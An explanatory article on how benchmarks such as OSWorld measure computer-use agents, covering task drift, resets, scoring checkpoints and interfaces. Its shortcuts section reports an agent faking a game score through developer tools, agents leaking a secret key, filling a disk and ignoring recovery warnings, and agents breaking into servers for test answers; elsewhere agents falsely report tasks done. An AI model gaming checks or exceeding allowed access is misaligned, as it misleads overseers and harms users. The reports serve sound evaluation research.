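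### How far existing tests have drifted

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the Internet, according to Epoch AI, so they may become easier, harder or impossible as websites change. The July 2025 repair also altered most of the tasks' instructions and evaluators, and XLANG Lab has since revised roughly another 10% of the instructions. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise even if the agents haven't improved.

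These percentages are large compared with the differences between leading agents. Ten percent of 361 tasks is about 36. In mid-2026 the leading agents scored between 79% and 83% on the old benchmark, a spread of about 14 tasks. Changes to live websites could therefore reorder the leaders if the agents were tested on different dates, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Xie and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. If a task asks for something like a researcher's citation count, the evaluator looks up the current number when it scores the attempt. This accounts for changes in the number, but the lookup also relies on a live page and may fail if that page changes.

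Benchmarks that run entirely on live websites go out of date much faster. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. An agent can sometimes still finish a task by a new route after the recorded one has disappeared. Xue and colleagues built a new benchmark of 300 tasks, Online-Mind2Web, and promised to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty. They grade difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, which is a reasonable way to keep the mix steady, but a replacement may still be harder or easier for an agent.

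Testers also disagree about which broken tasks to leave out. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *Back to Basics*, the same agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the 536 tasks left after the testers removed outdated tasks and sites that blocked them. The score rose even though they chose what to remove without looking at which tasks the agent had solved. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a review of scores on this benchmark, notes that one developer dropped eight tasks and that OpenAI dropped an unknown number for its agent Operator. The two companies reported scores of 85.8% and 87%, but a difference of about one point means very little when they may have tested on different tasks.

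Some teams now refresh their tasks before each round of testing. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a family of computer-use agents, rewrote 270 tasks in one benchmark to replace old dates and clarify the wording. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, each task is written and tested within about a week. *CAP* also recommends reporting the evaluation date next to the score. Readers can tell from the dates that two scores may not be comparable, but not how much of the difference is due to the agents.

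### Realism against repeatability

Yuan and colleagues describe a trilemma in which benchmarks for web agents can't be realistic, repeatable and easy to expand all at once. Live websites are realistic but change without notice. Private copies stay the same but lack the clutter of the real web, and people have to build them by hand.

OSWorld 2.0 mostly favors repeatability by hosting its own services. XLANG Lab and its collaborators wanted to avoid layouts that change, sites that block agents, and account histories that nobody can recreate. They also send the agent repeatable messages during the task, which restores some of the change that a closed environment lacks.

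GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned partial scores of 45% to 46% on the dynamic tasks, compared with about 49% on the whole benchmark. This gap of three or four points is weak evidence that changes during the tasks lowered the scores, because there are only ten dynamic tasks and they may be difficult in other ways. But a more direct study of the attempts found that the agents often missed information that arrived while they were working.

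Scripted change is limited, however well it is engineered, because the testers decide in advance what will change and must know the right response in order to score it. Yuan and colleagues consider the trilemma solved because their software generates repeatable sites with pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. These disturbances make the sites less tidy, but they were also planned in advance. A real redesign may break an agent in a way that nobody expected, which is much of the reason for testing on live sites.

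*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on redesigned websites while keeping the goals and data the same. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on web design from different periods. Qwen-3 VL 8B, working from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the version. When it read the page's HTML instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%, probably because redesigns alter a page's appearance more than its code. Humans completed about 97% of the tasks on every version.

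Training made some agents more fragile. A small text model trained only on the oldest version scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on the fifth, which is modern. After training on five versions, the same model scored 29.7% on a sixth it had never seen. All these models are small and far behind the leading agents of 2026, so we can learn little about current systems from the exact scores. The experiment also keeps each version fixed for the whole test, so it measures how well an agent copes with an unfamiliar layout. It doesn't measure whether an agent notices that old habits no longer work, which is the problem a person faces when opening a familiar program after an update.

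### What restoring the snapshot removes

Operating systems appealed to Etzioni as test environments partly because they kept changing while an agent used them. Testers who restore the machine before every task seem to lose this advantage.

The objection is right that resets erase the agent's own effects between tasks. A file that the agent deletes by mistake in one task is back for the next, and a useful script that it wrote is gone. But the environment can still change within an episode, and resets don't undo changes on outside websites. Testers usually reset the agent's memory along with the machine. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) distinguishes stateless execution, in which every task begins with a new session and a clean workspace, from stateful execution, in which the same session and workspace continue. A stateless agent with a fixed model can't learn from one task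 to the next, however much the computer changes.

OSWorld tasks cannot simply run one after another without a reset, because one task may close a program that the next one needs or overwrite a file that the next task's evaluator expects. For *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched for tasks that could safely follow each other and assembled 347 chains of two to four tasks. They either gave the agent the whole chain at once or revealed one task at a time without restoring the snapshot in between. The best of four agents completed 31% of the chains.

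If an agent completed 80% of single tasks and each success were independent, it would finish 64% of the chains of two, 51% of the chains of three and 41% of the chains of four. The actual result is well below this, which suggests that combining tasks adds difficulty. The comparison is rough, because the chains use only 189 of the 361 tasks and each agent had a single run. The selection also leaves out some of the most interesting cases, since destructive tasks were somewhat less likely to be included in a chain. When the tasks were given one at a time, the evaluator scored each as soon as it ended, so an agent lost no credit if it later spoiled that work.

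In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran much longer sequences. An agent worked through up to 20 tasks on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 programming problems from the same software project, keeping its conversation and its own files throughout. The phone's contents also carried over, but the researchers reset the project's code to the correct starting version before each problem. They kept the original tasks and graders, so they could compare every result with the same task done from a fresh start.

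Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way, on average, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. All three worked differently and wrote 20% to 60% less output. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the script in later tasks, where it would miss any contacts beyond that number. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit of this kind, and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked whether they had everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap. A test that wipes the disk after each task could not have revealed the problem with reusing such scripts.

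Even a long sequence without resets may not measure learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmark tasks are too varied and independent for experience of one to help much with another, and that a strong model can do well on them without learning anything. Its own tasks share a hidden pattern. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and earns more reward for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

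Asawa and colleagues measure learning by running the same system with and without its accumulated experience. If $\bar r^{\,sf}$ is the average reward with it, $\bar r^{\,sl}$ the average without it, and $r_{max}$ the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf} - \bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{\,sl}}$$

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1. It improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its gain is 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, had a gain of 25.4% and did better than systems with specially designed memories. Many agents kept relying on early mistaken conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

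A score on a sequence is harder to interpret without this comparison. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 sequences of five professional assignments each, and the agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences. When an agent fails an assignment, all the later ones in that sequence stay locked and count as failed, so the 47.7% reflects both the ability to learn and the ability to do the first assignment at all.

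Testers can therefore keep both a repeatable starting point and the lasting effects of the agent's actions by restoring the snapshot before each sequence of tasks instead of before each task. This makes the results less statistically precise, because tasks in one sequence are no longer independent and a single bad script can spoil many of them. For this reason, Froger and colleagues calculated their margins of error from whole sequences, and their 420 programming problems formed only 11 sequences.

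## Deciding when a computer task is done

Go has rules that determine when a game is over and who has won, but office work on a computer doesn't, so the makers of a benchmark have to decide what counts as finishing each task. They usually work from an instruction of one or two sentences, and they write the check before any agent has tried the task, so they have to foresee both the acceptable results and the bad ones that the check could wrongly accept.

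### Instructions and checks that don't match

Two reviewers at Epoch AI examined OSWorld's tasks and were surprised by how often the hardest part was working out what the user meant. In one task, the user writes "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", then asks for center alignment on slide 4 and left alignment on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or only the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes are grouped into one object, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group. One reviewer considered the task fatally ambiguous. The other correctly guessed that the agent should align the text in the top box of each group.

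The reviewers noticed that those who knew more about the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task hopeless. An OSWorld score therefore depends partly on knowing how office workers use a word like "align". This knowledge is useful in an assistant, but an agent that lacks it can fail even if it operates the software perfectly.

Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the students who tried the original set succeeded on 72%. The true share could be higher, since students could pass an ambiguous task by guessing right, and the 28% leaves out those tasks.

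Some checks are stricter than the instruction. In one task, the user wants to see the cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The evaluator also requires noon on both days, which the user never mentioned, so an agent that chooses 10 a.m. fails despite doing everything the user asked.

Other evaluators are too lax. In one task, a user who can't click on the right cell asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. The evaluator accepts any reduction, so an agent would pass even if it shrank the sheet to 10%, which is too small to use.

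A few tasks have plainer faults. In one, the reference answer for a calculated price is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another relies on an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. In a third, the user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" The natural response is to give advice, but the agent passes only if it changes something on the computer.

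Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors, and considers this rate normal for AI benchmarks. One reviewer categorized every task and the other checked a random sample, so the figure depends heavily on one person's judgment. Because overly strict checks lower scores and lax ones raise them, the estimate doesn't imply that a perfect agent would score 90%.

### When to refuse, ask or stop

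Some OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8% without touching the computer. Testers can detect an agent that gives up too easily by scoring the possible and impossible tasks separately. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on an agent that scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, gives both scores for each program. In Chrome, the agent handled six of seven impossible tasks correctly and earned 34.6 points on 39 possible ones. In the image editor GIMP, it handled eight of nine impossible tasks correctly and earned 16 points on 17 possible ones. These results don't suggest that the agent declared tasks impossible too often, though both programs had few impossible tasks.

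It is hard to be sure that something is impossible, because an option that seems to be missing may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. People who labeled agents' attempts for a newer benchmark, OSWorld-Pro, also found this difficult, agreeing less often on whether a step's goal was feasible than on what that goal was.

Tasks can also be impossible by accident. One OSWorld task asks for the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery, and the folder where Linux would keep this information is empty.

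An agent might resolve many of these doubts by asking the user. According to Snorkel AI, which supported the development of OSWorld 2.0, agents in the original OSWorld had to do their best without asking questions. In OSWorld 2.0, they can question a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers tested the simulated user in 20 situations for each of 20 tasks and judged all its replies reasonable.

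One task shows why an agent sometimes needs to ask the user for something before finishing. The agent fills in an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors need for a US visa. After nine questionnaires, it should notice that the applicant's financial certificate covers only $12,000 of the required $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted a correct application, but still lost some credit because the evaluator standardized entries incorrectly.

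Only six of the 108 tasks are labeled for this kind of initiative, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well agents judge when to ask. The simulated user is also more patient than many real ones. An agent that checked every detail with its owner would avoid bad guesses but save the owner little time.

Agents often stop too soon. *OSWorld 2.0* labeled between 75% and 83% of the runs of four models "premature stop / false done". GPT-5.5 received this label in 90 of 108 runs, although it ran short of steps or time in only one. The agents also spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing their own mistakes.

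These labels call for some caution because GPT-5.5 assigned them, including those for its own runs, before people verified them. The category is also broad, covering both agents that left work undone and agents that finished without checking their work properly. But it fits the low completion rates, since the agents usually had steps left when they wrongly treated the task as finished.

### Damage and shortcuts

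A program that inspects the requested file can miss damage elsewhere on the computer. In one run on OSWorld 2.0, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, including a secret key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that the disk had 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

The benchmark has eight checks for such side effects, including leaked passwords, damaged documents and changed security settings. The results go in a separate safety report and do not affect the task score, so an agent can leak a password and still be scored as completing the task. Including the checks in the score would penalize the leak, but readers could no longer tell from the score alone whether the agent was incompetent or careless.

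Agents also reach the right final state by routes the testers did not intend. In the trajectories that XLANG Lab and its collaborators analyzed, GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 did so in 45. Sometimes this was harmless, but in other cases the agent repeatedly killed a program and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

One task asks the agent to reach a target score in the dinosaur game built into Chrome. Opus 4.7 used the browser's developer tools to set the score to 150 and send it to the server, and the evaluator passed the run. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), an announcement by the company behind the agent Sai, reports that the current evaluator gives zero to any run that uses those tools. Sai wrote a program that watched the screen and jumped over obstacles, and it scored 768, nearly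 six times the target. That score came from actual play, though arguably by the program rather than by Sai.

A stricter check can rule out a trick only after somebody has discovered it, and agents will probably find more tricks as they improve. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organizations' servers to obtain the answers to a test. A program that checked only the answers would have marked them correct.

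### How OSWorld 2.0 builds its checkpoints

A single pass-or-fail check works reasonably well for a two-minute job, but on a job of an hour or more, it gives a zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that only forgot an attachment. XLANG Lab and its collaborators therefore split each task's score across checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task, which the agent can satisfy in any order.

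Annotators trained by the team wrote about 90% of the tasks from start to finish, and a second annotator reviewed each draft for feasibility and unclear scoring. Once a task was ready to run, a coding agent wrote a first set of tests for its checkpoints. Two annotators then completed the task independently and checked that the checkpoints covered the main work and that no minor step carried too much weight. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, and the team studied their runs for loopholes and good solutions nobody had foreseen. The team revised the task after any disagreement and removed tasks that remained ambiguous or infeasible.

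In these reviews, the team looked for evaluators that could accept wrong results or reject correct ones. If the user wants the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. If the evaluator requires an exact format, it may reject a correct answer because of a harmless difference in spacing. The team loosened such checks where it could list the acceptable results, and otherwise made the instruction more precise or dropped the task.

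A language model judges what ordinary code can't, such as the tone of an email, but its judgments account for at most half of any task's score. The team tested candidate judges on three saved states from each of 20 tasks. The candidates' judgments matched human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints, and the team chose the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was more reliable on text than on images.

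This process is much more thorough than the original OSWorld's, but the cheated dinosaur game and the misjudged visa application still got through. The team therefore publishes corrections as numbered releases, and only scores from the same release are comparable.

### Scoring the steps

Checkpoints on the final state show which parts of the result are wrong, but not what the agent was doing when it went wrong. OSWorld-Pro, which NVIDIA researchers published in September 2026, scores the attempt itself. Its 305 tasks have 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and the agent generally has to complete each subgoal before starting the next.

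A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then went through recorded attempts and marked which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours, far too long to repeat for every new agent, so Wang and colleagues tested language models as replacements. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads a complete attempt, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in a single request. It agreed with the annotators on whether a subgoal was completed 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% agreement between the annotators and a second person.

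Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, against the 83.4% that Wang and colleagues cite for OSWorld. Step-by-step scoring may not be the reason for the lower score, because the tasks also differ. OSWorld-Pro tasks use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. MiniMax M3, a model with publicly available weights, scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, where it did worst on the unfamiliar systems. To isolate the effect of the scoring method, researchers would have to score the same attempts both ways.

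The ranking at the top is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, but on a test of 305 tasks, chance alone could move each score by nearly five points in either direction.

The step-by-step record is more informative than the total. In one run, Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but at one stage spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A final-state check would have shown only a success. Models also differed in how long they worked on infeasible subgoals. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each one it attempted, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

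The method requires someone to decide in advance which intermediate steps a sensible attempt contains, which Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid when they designed OSWorld. OSWorld-Pro even names an application for each step. An agent that replaces four of those steps with one short script may be hard to score fairly, even if the user would be happy with the result.

### How often a recorded failure is wrong

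*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified. Two language models reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the evaluator rejected the result. For example, one agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In seven cases (4.7%), the task itself was broken, like the one about the missing battery. Another five cases remained unclear. In OSWorld-Verified alone, ten of 57 verdicts were wrong, so many errors remained after the repairs of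 July 2025.

With 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The rate also depends on who is judging. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, which included the hardest cases, it ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of judgments.

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and that the same error rates apply to its 20 failures. About two of them were really successes, and about one came from a broken task that should not count. The corrected score is

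$$\frac{80 + 0.107 \times 20}{100 - 0.047 \times 20} = \frac{82.14}{99.06} \approx 82.9\%$$

The leading agents on OSWorld scored within about four points of each other in mid-2026, so an error of three points matters when comparing them, though it matters little when comparing a good agent with a poor one.

This calculation assumes that all 80 successes are real. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they give no rate for mistaken passes. The zoom and dinosaur tasks show that mistaken passes do happen. If 2.7% of the 80 successes were false, they would offset the two successes that the evaluator wrongly rejected.

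It also assumes that broken tasks will account for the same share of failures as agents improve, but that share is likely to rise. Suppose a weak agent fails 60 of the 100 tasks, and 4.7% of those failures, or about three, come from broken tasks. A better agent that fails only 20 tasks will still fail those broken tasks, which now make up about 14% of its failures.

### Partial scores and finished tasks

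The partial score and binary completion can give very different impressions of the same runs. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint $k$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{ik}$ be the checkpoint's weight, with the weights of each task adding up to 1. The score on task $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, c_{ik}$$

The partial score is then the average of $s_i$, and binary completion the share of tasks with $s_i = 1$.

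Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each with probability 0.97, independently of the others. Its average partial score would be 97%, but it would complete only $0.97^{27} \approx 44\%$ of such tasks, because completing a task requires passing every checkpoint.

The June 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 are very different. It had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with probability 0.548, it would have completed a task about once in 11 million attempts. The number of checkpoints varies by task, and tasks with fewer checkpoints are easier to complete by luck, but even a task with five would be completed only 5% of the time.

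The failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, while others go almost entirely right. Suppose the agent passes 99% of the checkpoints on 27% of the tasks and 38.5% on the rest. Its partial score would be 54.8% and its completion rate 20.6%, the same as the real results. Other mixtures would fit equally well.

One likely cause is that some tasks are harder than others. Stanford's AIMS Lab, on its *OSWorld 2.0* page, fitted the results of eight models with a formula that gives each task a single level of difficulty. For pairs of one success and one failure held out of the fitting, the formula rated the success as more likely about 94% of the time. Mistakes can also spread within a task. An agent that reads the wrong amount from a receipt may enter it in the form, the total and the covering email, and fail a checkpoint for each.

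The two measures together give the average score on the tasks that an agent did not complete. This average is $(P-B)/(1-B)$, where $P$ is the partial score and $B$ is binary completion. The table applies this formula to scores from Simular's announcement and from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

| Agent | Partial score | Binary completion | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
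| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43.1% |
| Sai (August 2026) | 73.0% | 28.25% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (OSWorld 2.1) | 77.7% | 44.3% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. More reasoning can also raise a model's partial score while lowering its completion rate. When Opus 5 went from high to extra-high reasoning effort, its partial score on the leaderboard rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, but its completion rate fell from 36.9% to 33.3%. With only 108 tasks, that fall could be due to chance.

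Binary completion is closer than a partial score to what a user means by getting the job done, but it is also more sensitive to faulty checks. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints has a 0.5% chance of rejecting correct work. A perfect agent's partial score would fall to 99.5%, while its completion rate would fall to $0.995^{27} \approx 87\%$. Correcting the evaluators can therefore change the completion rate substantially. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, with completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%. The higher rate is from OSWorld 2.1, a later release, and the change of release may account for much of the difference.

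Published scores differ in whether they give credit for partly completed tasks. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks agents by partial score because partial scores distinguish them better. Steel.dev also warns that its listed scores come from different releases, graders and subsets of the tasks.

In August 2026, Simular announced that Sai had achieved a "73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. Further down, the announcement lists 73.0% as the partial score and 28.25% as the binary rate. Simular also quoted partial scores for its competitors, so it compared the same measure, but "success rate" was the wrong name for it.

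Sai had left something wrong or missing in about 72% of the tasks, but the next day Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrote that roughly three-quarters of them could be handled without human intervention, and discussed the cost of dealing with the other 27%. A company that hired people to deal with 27% of the work would have more than two and a half times as many cases to correct as it expected. It would also have to find them, since an agent that stops too soon usually reports that it has finished.

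## How the choice of interface changes what is measured

A final-state evaluator gives full marks both to an agent that edited a spreadsheet with the mouse and to one that rewrote the file with a ten-line program. The two agents used different abilities, so what a score measures depends partly on which interfaces the testers allowed.

### Five channels into one machine

| Channel | What the agent receives | How it acts | Where it falls short |
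|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | An image of the display | Clicks at coordinates, keystrokes | Small text and small buttons |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the elements on the screen, with names, values and states | Picks an element from the list | Anything the program leaves off the list |
| Web page code | The HTML from which the browser builds the page | Picks an element in the code | Pages that paint their content as a picture |
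| Terminal | The text that commands print | Commands and scripts | Anything that has to look right |
| Application interface or tool protocol | The data that a function returns | Calls a named function, such as "duplicate slide" | Jobs for which nobody wrote a function |

The screen is the only channel that covers every program with a window. Programs supply their own accessibility trees, and the quality varies. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) notes that content a program draws itself may have no entry in the tree, and that items far down a long list may be missing until they appear on the screen. Web page code has a similar gap. The browser version of Excel draws much of its interface on a canvas, so an agent that reads the page's code won't find the cells.

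### One spreadsheet task by two routes

In one OSWorld task, which Epoch AI describes, the agent must fill every empty cell between B1 and E30 of a LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet with the value from the cell directly above. The range has 120 cells.

An agent limited to the screen first has to find the gaps in a screenshot of the grid, scrolling if row 30 lies below the edge of the window. For each gap, it can drag from the filled cell above it down to its last blank cell and press Ctrl+D, which copies the top cell into the rest of the selection. If the drag starts one row too low, the agent copies a blank, and if it ends one row too low, the agent overwrites a value the user wanted to keep. Once it has filled the gaps in all four columns, it checks the result and saves the file.

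An agent with a terminal can find out which file is open and run a script on it:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("sheet.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
book.save("sheet.xlsx")
```

The loop starts at row 2 because row 1 has nothing above it. It works from top to bottom, so a blank below another blank receives the value the script has just copied. With one number changed, the same script would handle 30,000 rows. It can also fail in its own ways. The agent may pick the wrong file or miss a cell that looks blank but contains a space. Calc also still has the old version open, so if anyone saves from that window later, the old data will replace the new.

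Using the screen requires the agent to read an image, point precisely, know Calc and keep its place in a long series of small actions. Writing a script requires programming and some knowledge of files. Both require the agent to understand the instruction, but an agent could be excellent at one and very poor at the other.

This matters for much of OSWorld. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In one, the user wants to use the command line to force a frozen program to quit. In about another 30%, including the spreadsheet task, the agent can use commands and Python scripts instead of doing much of the intended work on the screen. Leaving code tools out of the harness doesn't reliably prevent this. In a harness without code tools, the reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 download two Python libraries for handling tables, though they did not count how often this happened.

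These estimates limit how much of a score scripting can explain. Even if Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5%, passed every task in both groups with commands alone, it would still have needed 38.5 points from the remaining 55% of tasks, which depend on the screen. It must therefore have passed at least 70% of them. An agent that scores 45% could have done so with commands alone and might hardly be able to use a mouse.

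### The case for one human-style interface

In *CRADLE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a setting called General Computer Control, in which an agent must do any computer task using the screen and audio output as input and responding only with the keyboard and mouse. They argued that researchers usually define separate observations and actions for each program, so an agent built for one program cannot move to another. Many commercial programs don't provide the access needed to do this. A human-style interface lets an agent use any software that people can use, which is also why Universe used a remote desktop.

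The agent Cradle ran on GPT-4o. It received video of the screen recorded since its last action, and it could hold keys down or vary the speed of the mouse. It completed 40-minute missions in the game Red Dead Redemption 2 and built a city of a thousand people in Cities: Skylines. Nobody had adapted these games for AI research, so the results are good evidence that an agent using the screen, keyboard and mouse can operate software that it can't reach through other channels.

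However, the rule didn't isolate the model's abilities, because Tan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a memory, a library of reusable skills, and separate software for detecting objects in the image. Two agents can follow the rule and still get very different amounts of help from software between the screen and the model.

### The case for letting the agent choose

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft argue that a screen and a mouse suit human eyes and hands, and that models don't need them for everything. An agent may take many steps to locate a field by its coordinates when the program already lists the field's name and value. Their interface offers the terminal, the accessibility tree and the screen together, and lets the model choose among them.

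Mixing channels creates a new kind of error, because all three act on the same desktop. An agent may take a screenshot, press a button through the accessibility tree, and then use the screenshot to click on a spot that a new dialog box now covers. Before each click, the software therefore compares the current window layout with the last screenshot. If the layout has changed, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

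For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same models on the original OSWorld with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also supports all three channels. Each model kept the same harness and code tools in both conditions.

| Model | CUA Driver | Hybrid Computer Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7% | 67.6% |

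Every model improved, but by such different amounts that their order changed. Grok overtook Claude, and Gemini overtook GPT-5.4. Neither order is a fair ranking of the models, since Claude ran at low reasoning effort and the others at high or very high effort. But a buyer would have ranked these four agents differently depending on the interface, even though both offered the same kinds of access.

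Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 with one part of the setup removed at a time. With every part in place, it scored 65.6%. The score fell to 62.8% without the accessibility tree and to 64.0% without written instructions on how to use the tools. Without the screen, it was 66.1%, a difference within the normal variation between runs, though the agent needed 12% more steps. Like Epoch AI's estimates, this suggests that when the agent has other channels, OSWorld tests vision much less than one would expect from a benchmark built around a graphical desktop.

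An agent's habits also affect what a test measures. Claude used screenshots and the mouse for 94% of its calls to the desktop tools, while GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80% of its calls. In OSWorld-MCP, Jia and colleagues offered agents ready-made tools alongside the screen, but the highest tool invocation rate on the leaderboard was only 36.6%, so the models of 2025 often ignored tools that were available. A test that allows every interface therefore also measures whether an agent chooses sensibly among them, which Jia and colleagues consider part of using a computer well.

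### The same office work with and without a screen

By December 2026, the best agents could do short office jobs using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, tested agents this way on 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. A program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged 98%, but the score includes partial credit, so they may have completed fewer than 98% of the tasks perfectly.

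The company then took away the browser and let the models edit the same files with code. Scores for the top models rose by two to three points. The cost of an attempt fell from $0.17 to about $0.09 for Terra, and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus. For these models and tasks, the choice of interface mainly changed the cost, but cost can affect scores if a benchmark limits how much an agent may spend. The comparison is slightly uneven because some instructions name actions in the Office interface, such as cutting text with Ctrl+X, and the company left them unchanged for the code runs.

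Most of the remaining losses came from errors in visual perception. Opus lost points only on two tasks that involved following a drawn line, and scored 100% on the other 50. Neither Opus nor Terra lost points through errors in clicking, typing or saving, although inaccurate clicking had been a main weakness of models in 2024.

### Six platforms through one kind of screen

In November 2026, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues) tested whether agents that see only screenshots can use any screen. It has 300 tasks: 48 each for Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. On the desktop systems, the agents wrote Python code to move the mouse and press keys, but the test harness blocked the libraries they would need to edit files or run commands directly. The human testers had basic computer skills and hadn't seen the tasks before.

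| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

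Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average, 8.8 points below people. That average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as the 48 tasks on each platform. If every task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra leads with 201 solved tasks to 200.

The differences between platforms are much larger. All three models beat people on Linux, but their best scores were 25.6 points below people's on macOS and 33.5 points below on iOS. With 48 tasks, chance could move a score near 50% by about 14 points in either direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these two gaps, though it could explain many of the smaller differences in the table.

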